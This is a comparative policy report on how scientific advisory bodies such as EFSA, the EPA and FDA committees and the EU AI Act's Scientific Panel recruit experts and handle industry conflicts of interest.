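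EFSA wrote its report before the chosen scientists had said whether they would accept, so the figure of 183 counts offers. The process was also slow. EFSA opened the call in February 2023, and the new members started seventeen months later, in July 2024. EFSA can add members to a panel during its term, up to a maximum of 21.

### Fields and countries with few candidates

The overall total hides shortages on particular panels. The 2017 round has figures for each one, based on applicants' first choice of panel:

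| Panel | Eligible applicants | Suitable | Proposed members | Suitable candidates per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food additives and flavourings | 50 | 25 | 17 | 1.5 |
| Food contact materials and enzymes | 49 | 32 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Plant health | 61 | 37 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Genetically modified organisms | 94 | 35 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Animal feed additives | 56 | 42 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Pesticides | 70 | 38 | 15 | 2.5 |
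| Nutrition and allergens | 99 | 53 | 16 | 3.3 |
| Animal health and welfare | 119 | 61 | 17 | 3.6 |
| Biological hazards | 130 | 62 | 17 | 3.6 |
| Contaminants | 117 | 62 | 17 | 3.6 |

EFSA had 25 suitable candidates who had named the food additives panel as their first choice, only eight more than the number of seats. A rule that excluded a third of them would have left too few to fill the panel, although EFSA could also consider people who had named it as their second choice. The two panels with the fewest suitable candidates per seat both assess products that companies want to sell. Many of the people who know such products well have worked with the companies, so one would expect independence rules to reduce the pool of candidates most on these panels. But the plant health panel had almost as few candidates per seat. A campaign group's count in 2013 found that it was the only panel on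 which members with industry ties were not in the majority, so some fields may simply have few specialists.

The supply by country is just as uneven. Kriz found that Italians made up 28% of EU applicants in 2023 but 13% of the EU population, while Germans made up 8% of applicants and 19% of the population. EFSA's location in Italy may be part of the reason. Selection reduced the imbalance somewhat, as EFSA proposed 29 of the 373 Italian applicants and 25 of the 106 Germans, but five nationalities still took 62% of the proposed seats. This was only slightly better than in 2018, when the European Commission complained in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* that a small number of member states supplied more than two-thirds of panel experts.

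### The dispute over industry ties

Corporate Europe Observatory and the journalist Stéphane Horel first screened EFSA's panels in 2013. They found that 122 of 209 experts (58%) had at least one conflict of interest involving industry, according to Food Packaging Forum. EFSA rejected the allegation that loopholes in its rules could compromise its science, Chemistry World reported in *European Food Safety Agency rebuffs accusations of loopholes* (2013). Corporate Europe Observatory later screened the panels EFSA appointed in 2015 and found such conflicts among 46% of 211 experts.

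The second count used experts' declared interests from the previous five years. An expert had a direct conflict if they owned shares in a company whose products EFSA regulates, or if such a company had paid them or their research team, for example through consultancy or research funding. An indirect conflict meant holding a position in an organisation that got more than 20% of its funding from such companies. Corporate Europe Observatory chose 20% because most scientific societies accept some sponsorship and a limit of zero would have been unrealistic.

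Much of the disagreement is about indirect conflicts. After a correction, the report put the share of experts with direct conflicts at 26.5%, with indirect conflicts at 30.3% and with both at 10.9%. So about 19% of experts, or two-fifths of those with any conflict, were listed only because of an organisation's funding. They included people at Fraunhofer, a large German contract research organisation that gets at least 35% of its money from the private sector. EFSA told journalists that the critics seemed to want to exclude people from several well-respected institutes, according to NutraIngredients' *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017).

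EFSA's point about the institutes was reasonable, but it does not apply to the direct conflicts, which more than a quarter of the experts had. The count also cannot establish that any of EFSA's opinions were wrong. Corporate Europe Observatory itself said that a conflict did not imply a lack of integrity, and it blamed EFSA for recruiting experts with conflicts. It argued that a regulator should not take the risk, because research on financial conflicts has found a measurable effect on conclusions.

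In 2017 EFSA had a two-year cooling-off period, but it applied only to interests related to the subject of the expert's panel. Research funding counted only if it made up more than 25% of the research budget the expert managed. The European Parliament wanted the two-year period to cover all material interests in companies whose products EFSA assesses, and in organisations those companies fund. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted a five-year period with no exceptions. EFSA's management replied that a wider rule would hinder its access to expertise.

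EFSA's June 2017 policy set a two-year cooling-off period for management posts, employment, consultancy and seats on scientific advisory bodies at organisations with commercial interests. A similar period applied to research funding, which EFSA had left out of its draft. The Commission thought this met some of the critics' concerns. Other stakeholders, including some member states, thought the rules were already too strict, and Ludden and colleagues advised EFSA not to tighten them further.

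The later figures give little sign that the new policy seriously harmed recruitment. Applications rose, and most of the candidates EFSA screened in the 2023 round passed. If everyone who passed went forward, EFSA rejected about 14 people on independence grounds while filling 183 places. This probably understates the effect of the rules, because scientists who expected to fail would not have applied. Ludden and colleagues proposed a short check for conflicts before the full application, so that the rules would not deter people who were merely unsure whether they would pass. A record of those checks would also help show how many scientists the rules exclude.

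GMWatch, a campaign site, later reported that almost half of the 16 members of a newly appointed panel on genetically modified organisms were involved in developing genetically modified plants, and that five had applied for patents. A scientist can develop a plant without any money from a company, so this figure measures something different from the 46%, and the two cannot show a trend.

### Getting company knowledge without company members

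Corporate Europe Observatory also suggested that EFSA invite industry scientists to hearings instead of giving them panel seats, and leave the discussion and drafting to experts without financial conflicts, as the International Agency for Research on Cancer does. EFSA has held hearings more systematically over time, according to the Commission's 2018 review. The proposal would work best where a panel needs an explanation of a product or process. It would help less if the only people able to judge the evidence were the industry scientists excluded from the discussion.

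The law also requires a company seeking approval for a regulated product to give EFSA studies showing that the product is safe. The panel can therefore examine unpublished data without having a company employee as a member. Critics object that the applicant pays for the studies and that some of the data remain confidential. The Commission responds that specialised laboratories carry out most of the studies to international standards, and that EFSA also reviews public research. EFSA considered about 700 studies in all for the renewal of the weedkiller glyphosate. Without a comparable legal requirement for developers, an AI panel would depend much more on what they chose to disclose.

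### Working groups and lists of outside experts

The panels are only part of EFSA's scientific workforce. In 2018 the Commission counted 215 panel members and around 1,500 contributing experts. Many of these experts serve on working groups, which may include people from outside the panels. Under the founding regulation, the Scientific Committee sets up working groups where necessary, particularly for subjects that no panel covers, and draws on their expertise for its opinions.

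EFSA finds some of these outside members on its reserve list. In 2024 it proposed 614 candidates for the list, who had passed the scientific test but not received a seat. EFSA can call on them for working groups or vacant seats until the end of June 2029. Ludden and colleagues suggested dividing the work further by giving mid-career scientists grants or contracts for routine tasks, such as parts of literature reviews, so that senior experts could concentrate on harder judgments.

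It is even easier to contribute to the European Commission's own scientific committees on public health, consumer safety and the environment. The Commission uses its *Database of Experts* to recruit scientists for specific issues, either as members of working groups or for hearings and workshops. Applicants need good English and a relevant degree, preferably postgraduate, and they submit a form, a CV and a list of publications. By contrast, in 2017 EFSA found applicants for its panels ineligible mainly because they had less than seven years of relevant experience. If neither the database nor the committees' reserve list covers a field, the Commission may issue a separate call.

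Both examples show that a formal standing body can use many more scientists than it has seats, and can bring in a specialist without reopening its whole membership. But they do not show that working groups attract scientists who would refuse a seat. The people on EFSA's reserve list had applied for full membership, so they were already willing to serve. Registering in a database commits a scientist to very little, so the number of names in it would not show how many would agree to serve when asked. Measuring the effect of working groups on recruitment would require comparing EFSA with similar bodies that recruit in the same fields but have no working groups. EFSA's own panels cannot provide that comparison because working groups have been part of its design from the beginning.

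## United States science committees at the EPA and the FDA

EFSA has its own rules, whereas many US committees share one law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act. About 1,000 committees operate under it at any time, according to *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Two agencies provide evidence that is hard to find elsewhere. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed who could sit on its committees, and GAO counted the members before and after. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), committee members vote in public and the agency has released details of many of their ties to drug companies, so researchers can compare members' votes with their ties.

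### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

A committee may not meet until the agency has filed its charter, whose terms include costs and record-keeping. The charter expires after two years unless the agency renews it or a statute sets a different period, so most permanent American committees operate under a series of two-year charters. Renewal can be delayed. In September 2020, GAO recommended that the FDA renew the charter of its Pediatric Advisory Committee, and the FDA did so in July 2022, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026).

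Some committees are harder to close because a statute requires them. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to have an independent committee, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, to help it review national air-quality standards every five years. Its seven members must include a physician, a representative of state air-pollution agencies and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. The head of the EPA, the Administrator, cannot abolish the committee but chooses its members.

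The Act also requires a committee's membership to be balanced in the points of view represented and the functions it has to perform, but sets no minimum share of scientists. For one committee on pesticides, the EPA planned to consider candidates from farm worker organisations, the pesticide industry, several levels of government and public health bodies. A committee made up mostly of professors might fail the balance requirement, or might meet it if the task were purely scientific. Challenges to an agency's judgement of balance are hard to win in court. GAO cites research showing that judges have either refused to rule on the question or deferred heavily to the agency.

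The EPA's handbook sets out these duties as a series of steps. An official invites nominations, checks that the nominees are interested and available, and compares them with the selection criteria. The official then draws up a "draft membership grid" that names at least one preferred candidate and one alternate for each point of view, with reasons. The Administrator or the deputy makes the final choice. Candidates do not seem scarce. In fiscal year 2017 the EPA received about 100 nominations for 18 seats on its Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, and another committee had 34 nominees for two vacancies. These ratios are similar to or higher than EFSA's, but EFSA counts people who completed an application, while a nominee may only have answered an email.

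Meetings are public unless an exception applies, such as for trade secrets. The agency announces them in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, usually at least 15 days ahead, and keeps minutes that anyone can read. Scientists who join must therefore expect to disagree publicly with colleagues and sometimes with a company.

The ethics rules depend on how the agency classifies a member. Special government employees, who give their own independent judgment, must disclose their financial interests, and an ethics official must certify that they comply with the rules. Representatives, who speak for an outside group, generally face neither requirement, so a company's delegate may go through fewer checks than a university toxicologist on the same committee. This has some logic because everybody knows whom the delegate speaks for, but it works only if the agency classifies people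 honestly and the rest of the committee weighs the delegate's views with that affiliation in mind.

The checks also need staff, and the EPA's ethics office had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff at times in 2017. GAO examined the disclosure forms of 74 special government employees whom the EPA had appointed or reappointed, and found that no ethics official had signed off 17 of the forms (23%). GAO could not tell whether 42 of the forms had been reviewed on time, because nobody had recorded when they arrived. It did not look into whether any of the 74 employees had a conflict of interest, so its findings do not show whether these paperwork failures let one through.

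### Subcommittees and panels outside the Act

Most of the Act's duties apply only to the parent committee. A subcommittee that reports to its parent generally needs no charter of its own and does not have to meet in public, but the parent must deliberate on the subcommittee's work. If the parent adopts that work without further discussion, or if the subcommittee advises the agency directly, the openness rules apply to the subcommittee too. Members who are special government employees are subject to the ethics rules on both parent committees and subcommittees.

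A subcommittee is often easier to abolish than a parent committee that a statute requires. In October 2018 the EPA disbanded a subcommittee that was helping the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee review the standards for particulate matter (fine airborne particles), and dropped plans for another on ozone. The statute protected the seven-member parent committee but left most of its specialist support at the Administrator's discretion, so the members had to do the particulate matter review without the subcommittee.

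The FDA can also bring in specialists by appointing temporary members for a single meeting. The panels are permanent, but many of the people at any given meeting serve for only a day or two. The two committees that review opioid drugs have 11 core voting seats each, yet between June 2018 and May 2025 the agency invited an average of 29 members to each of their 17 meetings. Even when both committees met together, temporary members must have filled some of the places.

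An agency can also use a body that the Act does not cover. In 2025 the FDA held five meetings of what it calls expert panels, roundtables of scientists who discuss evidence and offer recommendations. FDA officials told GAO that the Act does not apply to these panels. The Act's rules on balance and openness therefore help only if the agency is willing to put its questions to a committee that has to follow them.

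### The EPA's 2017 directive

On 31 October 2017 EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt issued a directive with four rules for the agency's committees. No member could hold a current EPA grant. State, tribal and local governments were to have a prominent role where appropriate. Members should come from a wider range of states and regions, and the agency should rotate them regularly to bring in fresh views.

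The grant rule attracted most of the criticism. The EPA funds a good deal of university research on pollution and health, so the rule excluded some of the researchers who worked on the committees' subjects. The directive presented the rule as a way to keep committee members independent of the EPA. Pruitt also said that the committees did not fairly represent the country's regions or the industries that EPA rules affect (Friedman, 2019, *EPA Broke Rules in Shake-Up of Science Panels, Federal Watchdog Says*).

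At a congressional hearing, Representative Mikie Sherrill complained that Pruitt had banned some researchers while allowing people paid by industry to serve (Government Executive, 2019). The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GAO Report on EPA's Science Advisory Panels* describes Pruitt's directive as keeping academic scientists off the committees by redefining what counted as a conflict of interest.

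Both sides were partly right about how money affects judgment. A professor whose laboratory depends on EPA grants might hesitate to embarrass the agency. But an EPA grant does not usually give its holder a stake in whether a pollution limit is strict or lenient, whereas a refinery's consultant may well have one. If the worry was that grant holders would favour the EPA, recusing them from discussions of their own research programme would have addressed much of it with less loss of expertise.

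The EPA's Science Advisory Board reviews the science behind the agency's regulations, and its Board of Scientific Counselors advises on the agency's own research. GAO compared the membership of these two large committees on the day before President Trump's inauguration in January 2017 with their membership about 15 months later. It made the same comparison for the periods after January 2009 and January 2013.

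| Committee | Period beginning | Academics at the start | Academics about 15 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board | January 2009 | 33 of 40 (83%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
| Science Advisory Board | January 2013 | 40 of 49 (82%) | 37 of 51 (73%) |
| Science Advisory Board | January 2017 | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Board of Scientific Counselors | January 2009 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
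| Board of Scientific Counselors | January 2013 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Board of Scientific Counselors | January 2017 | 11 of 17 (65%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

On the Board of Scientific Counselors, the smaller of the two boards, government gained three members (from three to six) and industry gained two (from one to three). On the Science Advisory Board, the number of consultants rose from none to five, and the share of members from the South rose from 28% to 52%.

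In its reply, printed in GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees*, the EPA stated that 77% was too large a share for academics as a single stakeholder group and that it had "intentionally decreased" the share in the name of balance. It did not claim that academics had lost interest. "Stakeholder group" is an odd description of academics, because professors of toxicology, statistics and economics share a type of employer and little else, and have no common position to defend as a union or trade association does. The Act's language about points of view still left the EPA free to count them as one group.

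The EPA disputed some of GAO's counts. It put the earlier membership of the Board of Scientific Counselors at 19, including 13 academics, which would make the fall slightly steeper. It also said that five of the 19 had to leave because they had reached a six-year limit. The board's five subcommittees, which a count of full members leaves out, had kept about the same share of academics throughout, according to the EPA. If so, academics continued to prepare much of the board's work after they lost their majority on the full board, which approved that work.

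It is much harder to establish how much of the fall came from the grant rule. The directive came more than nine months into GAO's 15-month period, so some members had probably left before then. The rules on geography, government members and rotation would have changed the membership even without a ban on grants. GAO does not report how many members or nominees held EPA grants, which would be the most useful figure. The ban applied to every EPA committee, but of the five whose composition GAO could analyse, only these two changed notably. GAO pooled the other three because they were small, so it could have missed a change in one of them.

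The EPA had also changed how it chose members. For 20 appointments to the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee in fiscal year 2018, staff did not prepare the usual membership grids. Instead, senior managers asked for briefings and chose from the whole list of nominees. The EPA called this more rigorous and said it was within the Administrator's discretion. GAO objected that the appointment files no longer contained the staff's reasons and that the agency could not show how it had chosen the best-qualified and most balanced membership. In BuzzFeed News' *Trump's EPA Picked Science Advisors By A Secret Process*, Christopher Zarba, a former director of the board's staff office, said the old process had ensured expertise in the fields that upcoming reviews needed.

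Political leaders who wanted fewer academics might have got them without a ban on grant holders. The before-and-after comparison is therefore good evidence that a government can cut the academic share of a standing, chartered committee by a third or more within 15 months, but poor evidence of what such a ban would do under officials who still wanted academics. It also does not measure whether the advice got worse. A critic quoted in Inside Climate News' *Trump’s EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds* blamed the changes for delaying decisions on environmental hazards, but nobody has compared the quality of the committees' reports.

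Scientists and environmental groups challenged the directive in three lawsuits. Trial courts in Washington, D.C., and Massachusetts dismissed two of them in early 2019, and appeals courts revived both in 2020. The D.C. appeals court held that the EPA had not adequately explained why it was abandoning its earlier policy of letting grant holders serve. In the third case, a federal court in New York reached a similar conclusion in February 2020 and later struck down the grant rule. The EPA did not appeal. These rulings did not decide whether an agency could exclude grant holders if it gave better reasons.

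New administrations dismissed committee members even after the rule ended. In March 2021 the Biden administration's Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed all the members of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee and started recruiting again. In January 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, the EPA again dismissed the members of both committees. The committees continued because they are established by statute, but a scientist considering a seat has less security than the permanent mandate suggests, since a new administration can abruptly end a member's term.

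### How the FDA handles members' ties

FDA committees advise on questions such as whether the agency should approve a new drug. Members usually vote, and the FDA then makes its own decision. Most are academics or clinicians, and many have worked with drug companies. The FDA has relied far more on recusal and waivers than on keeping such people off its committees.

Before each meeting, members fill in a form listing investments, consultancy work, grants and other interests connected with the topic, including those of spouses and dependent children. The FDA does not check the form against other sources, because officials regard these as unreliable or not directly relevant. If staff find a conflict, the member either sits out the meeting or gets a waiver. The FDA can grant a waiver if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work, or if the need for their expertise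 outweighs the conflict. If a relationship only appears to be a conflict, the FDA can issue a separate "appearance authorization".

GAO describes a waiver for a member who was invited to a January 2025 meeting on an injection for leg pain and owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA considered the member's expertise necessary and noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's non-property investments. It published the waiver before the meeting and announced it at the start.

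Between June 2018 and autumn 2024, the FDA's drug committees other than the main opioid committee issued 2,566 invitations to members and recorded 123 recusals (about 5%) and 51 waivers (2%). The cancer drugs committee accounted for 673 of the invitations, 57 of the recusals and 24 of the waivers, perhaps because it is hard to find leading oncology researchers whom no company has paid. Even on that committee, the FDA excluded fewer than one in ten of the people it invited to a meeting, although scientists with heavy industry ties may never have sought a seat.

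A 2007 law capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant and lowered the cap each year. A 2012 law removed the cap and required the FDA to publish guidance on how it judges members' interests. GAO found in March 2026 that the agency still had not done so, and that it had withdrawn its previous guidance in 2019. The health department accepted GAO's recommendation to set a timetable.

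Industry representatives fall outside this system. They openly represent companies and, on the opioid committees, do not vote. In April 2025 the FDA Commissioner, citing low public trust, announced that the agency would remove them wherever the law allowed. The law requires an industry representative on certain drug committees. Removing these representatives takes away the industry voice that other members can most easily discount, but it does not affect the private ties of voting members, which the voting studies examine.

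### Pham-Kanter's study of votes

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) is the largest of the studies described here. It covers 1,379 members of the FDA's drug committees who voted between 1997 and 2011. They cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions across 379 meetings. Pham-Kanter used a statistical model to estimate whether members with a financial tie were more likely than those without one to vote for the sponsor, the company whose product was under review.

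Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2016) separates ties to the sponsor alone from ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. In its data, 34% of reported conflicts involved consulting, 25% ownership, 19% paid speaking and 13% a grant or contract to the member's employer. At the median meeting, about 13% of those attending had a reported conflict.

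The table gives her main results. The last column expresses them as percentages for a hypothetical case in which members without ties vote for the sponsor 60% of the time.

| Member's tie | Odds ratio, against members with no tie | p-value | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only, any kind | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

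Members with ties only to competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties. Members who held shares only in the sponsor, or were paid to speak only by the sponsor, also tended to vote more favourably. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties.

Pham-Kanter concluded that bias appears among members with exclusive ties and not among those with ties to several firms. One possible reason is that someone who advises five rival companies loses little by annoying one of them, and may have broader knowledge of the drugs in the field. She told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and that simply counting them would make the FDA lose some good members along with the bad.

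The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the p-values, are roughly 1.04 to 2.1 for exclusive ties and 0.8 to 1.75 for ties to several firms. They overlap heavily, so the contrast between the two is uncertain. The study provides moderate evidence that exclusive ties go with favourable votes, but it does not rule out an equally large effect for members with several ties. The advisory-board result looks stronger, with an interval of about 1.6 to 15, but the true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large. Testing many kinds of tie also tends to produce a few striking results by chance.

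The financial ties were also not assigned at random. A company looking for advisers will naturally approach researchers who already think its drug is promising, and they would probably have voted for it without being paid. Members who work for several firms may also differ from those who work for one in seniority, speciality or temperament. The FDA had screened the members before they voted and had often excluded those with the most serious conflicts, so the effect might be larger on a panel that screened nobody. Separating the effect of the money from the prior opinions of the people who accept it would require something like randomly choosing which conflicted members to excuse, which no agency is likely to try.

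### Studies that support or dispute it

Pham-Kanter returned to a question that earlier work had not settled. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2006, Peter Lurie and colleagues found that at least one member or consultant had a conflict at 73% of 221 meetings, and that 28% of individual members and voting consultants had one (reported in Lenzer 2006, *Conflicts of interest are common at FDA*). Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would have made the margins less favourable to the drug under review but would not have reversed the majority in any case studied.

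The FDA then commissioned the consultancy ERG to extend that analysis to medical devices and biological products, covering meetings from 2001 to early 2008. ERG's 2009 study found no statistically significant relationship between members' ties and their votes. Pham-Kanter's explanation was that her much larger dataset could detect relationships that earlier studies had missed. That is plausible for an effect of this size, particularly since it may appear only among members with exclusive ties.

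Lurie's finding about majorities matters as much as any odds ratio, because a government may care more about whether the committee gives the wrong advice than about whether individual members lean towards a company. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on further research suggesting that conflicts have little effect on the outcome of votes. But recounting the votes without conflicted members does not account for their influence on others in the meeting. A respected cardiologist with ties to a company who speaks early and confidently in favour of its drug might sway three colleagues with no ties, and a recount would treat those three votes as independent.

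Some researchers suspect that members' financial ties to companies partly reflect their expertise. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, point out that companies hire people who know the field, so comparing members with and without ties may also mean comparing more expert members with less expert ones. They collected data on members' degrees, age, areas of expertise and scientific contributions to study ties and expertise together. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, also examined whether ties to drug companies bias members' votes.

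A George Mason University study, quoted in Policy & Medicine, offered more direct support for the idea. It found that the decisions of committees with conflicted members surprised investors less often and were closer to outside experts' predictions. The researchers thought this might reflect greater expertise. It could also reflect predictable bias, because investors can often find out which members have ties to the company and, if they expect those members to favour it, will build that expectation into the share price. A better test would follow the drugs for years to see which committees had been right about their safety, though few drugs fail clearly enough to make such a comparison easy.

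By 2024 the evidence on whether members' conflicts of interest were linked to their votes was still mixed. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reached that judgment in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, which reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022. Some of the studies found no significant association, and several suggested that conflicts had become less common after the 2007 law.

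The results for members of the public who speak at the meetings were much more consistent. Speakers with financial conflicts had between 3 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. That is unsurprising, since a company has an incentive to pay the travel costs only of patients who like its drug. The FDA encourages but does not require these speakers to disclose such support. At the opioid meetings GAO examined, speakers made a disclosure statement in 109 of 137 presentations, most often that they had no related interest.

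FDA drug committees usually include a patient representative and a consumer representative, whom the conflict rules tend to overlook. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, traced the advocacy groups in which these representatives were active and looked up the groups' funders. Of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, 38% included a patient or consumer representative with active ties to a group that drug companies helped to fund. At 11% of meetings, the company whose drug was under review was one of the funders.

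These are ties between a member's organisation and a company, like the indirect conflicts that caused much of the argument over EFSA, and many members receive no money from the company personally. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes. They probably undercounted the ties, because they assumed that a group had no drug-company donors whenever they could not find a donor list. Members often did not mention the affiliation at the meeting. The FDA's form covers such relationships under the heading "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the page space. A member could easily fill in the form honestly and still omit the connection a critic would later consider most relevant.

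## The European Union's AI expert group of 2018 and its Scientific Panel of 2026

The European Commission has twice recruited a large group of outsiders to advise it on AI. In 2018 it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body whose members included company employees, academics and campaigners. In June 2026 it appointed the Scientific Panel, which the EU's AI Act requires. Employees of AI providers may not join the panel, but companies can have seats on a separate Advisory Forum.

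The 2018 group wrote general principles, whereas the panel helps enforce a law, so the differences between them cannot be attributed to a permanent charter alone. The comparison does show what the Commission and the EU's lawmakers changed once the advice could affect particular companies.

### The High-Level Expert Group

The European Commission created the expert group to help carry out its AI strategy of April 2018. The strategy aimed to strengthen European industry and its use of AI, prepare for AI's economic and social effects, and give Europe an ethical and legal framework. Stix (2021) describes the members as 52 experts who advised the Commission on ethics, investment and policymaking. Any EU citizen could comment through a parallel forum, the European AI Alliance.

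Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. Other members came from universities, companies such as Google, IBM, SAP and Zalando, and civil society organisations including the consumer federation BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now. No legislation required the group to exist, and its mandate ended in July 2020.

The members divided into two working groups, one for ethics guidelines and one for policy and investment recommendations. They published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and issued the final version in April 2019. The final version, which was voluntary for companies, gives seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

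Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, attacked the guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when they came out. He called the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies encourage ethical debate to delay binding rules. He counted four ethicists among the 52 members and thought industry had far too much weight. His task had been to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, the chair asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and industry representatives and some other members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines discuss such uses as "critical concerns".

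This is one participant's account, but the change in wording is visible in the text. Metzinger also conceded that the guidelines were the best in the world at the time. Later events weaken his complaint somewhat. Even if the companies' objections decided the wording of the guidelines, in June 2019 the same group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act of 2024 prohibits some forms of social scoring. The Act does not cover military autonomous weapons, because it does not apply to military systems.

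The group also had to advise on investment, about which a committee of ethicists would have known little. That was a good reason to include company members, but it didn't justify letting them negotiate limits on their own products. The Commission could have kept them in the investment working group and asked others to draft the limits, though the full group would still have had to approve the text.

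### The Scientific Panel's tasks

The panel works mainly on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, although the AI Act also covers other kinds of AI. The Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model is this capable if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers.

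Under *Article 68* of the Act, members must work impartially and may not take instructions from anyone. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists the panel's main tasks:

- warning the AI Office of possible systemic risks
- helping to develop methods and benchmarks for testing models
- advising on which models to classify as having systemic risk
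- helping national market surveillance authorities, which enforce much of the Act in their own countries, when they ask.

The Commission may also appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. These members serve as both evaluators and advisers. If the evaluation might affect a member's independence on a panel task, the Commission must give that task to someone else.

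### Rules on membership

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The panel may have up to 60 experts, and the Commission sets the number for each term after consulting the AI Board, where member states are represented. It chose 60 for the first term. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission may renew with no stated limit.

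The panel continues to exist in law when its members' terms end. Members also have more protection than the American advisers whom successive EPA administrators dismissed all at once. The regulation lets the Commission dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, and the call also lets it dismiss one who can no longer contribute effectively. Neither document provides for dismissing the whole panel mid-term. But terms last only two years, and members who want another rely on the institution they advise to reappoint them.

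The nationality rules apply to the 27 EU states and to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area. Each of these countries should have at least one national on the panel and may have no more than three. Nationals of the 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of 60. The Commission may leave a country out if no applicant from it meets the criteria, or if including one would leave a gap in the panel's expertise. It must prefer the candidate from the under-represented gender when two are equally qualified.

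A candidate needed a PhD in a relevant subject or equivalent experience, as well as a record of scientific impact. The alternative to a PhD matters in this field because some of the people who test frontier models never finished a doctorate. Candidates also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

| Area | Examples given in the call |
|---|---|
| Testing of models | Benchmarks, adversarial testing, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful |
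| Risk assessment | Risk modelling, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) |
| Technical safeguards | Safety training, filters, watermarks |
| Misuse and deployment | Chemical and biological risks, mass manipulation, discrimination |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting software flaws, autonomous attacks |
| Providers' own security | Theft or leaks of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned |
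| Emergent risks | Deceptive behaviour, self-replication, failures of containment |
| Computing power | Measuring the computation used in training and checking companies' claims about it |

The call looked for knowledge that is common inside frontier developers, especially on safeguards and their own security, while excluding their current staff.

Applicants sent a statement of up to two pages, a CV of about four pages and a declaration of interests. They could add a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise. The European Commission told them to expect to attend regular meetings, do preparatory reading and comment on drafts.

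### Independence from AI providers

During the term, a member may not be employed by, or have a contract with, a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. In the Act, "provider" includes small firms selling AI software as well as frontier developers. The regulation describes the barred relationship as one "which could affect" the member's independence, which may leave room for harmless contracts. The call has no such qualification, and it applied the ban from the date of application, so a company scientist could not apply first and resign after winning a seat.

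Neither document requires a cooling-off period, so a person who left a frontier developer in August 2025 could have applied that September. The panel's members include Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. They know how a frontier developer works and are no longer on its payroll, though a recent employee may still have friends or shares there, or strong opinions about the company.

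The declaration of interests is supposed to disclose such ties. It covers jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal work over the previous five years, and membership of management or scientific advisory bodies. Applicants also declare research support that they or their institution received in that period, and their current investments above a threshold. They must include relevant interests of close family members and keep the declaration up to date. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints, and its secretariat is responsible for identifying and managing conflicts.

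Research grants are a harder case. A company that funds a university laboratory usually contracts with the university, so the professor in charge may be neither its employee nor its contractor. The professor would have to declare the money, but the rule does not clearly exclude them. Before the Commission wrote the regulation, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (Shrishak and Ryan, 2024), published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. It said the Commission should eliminate conflicts of interest instead of managing them. Citing a March 2024 court ruling in a pharmaceuticals case, it warned that companies could overturn decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial.

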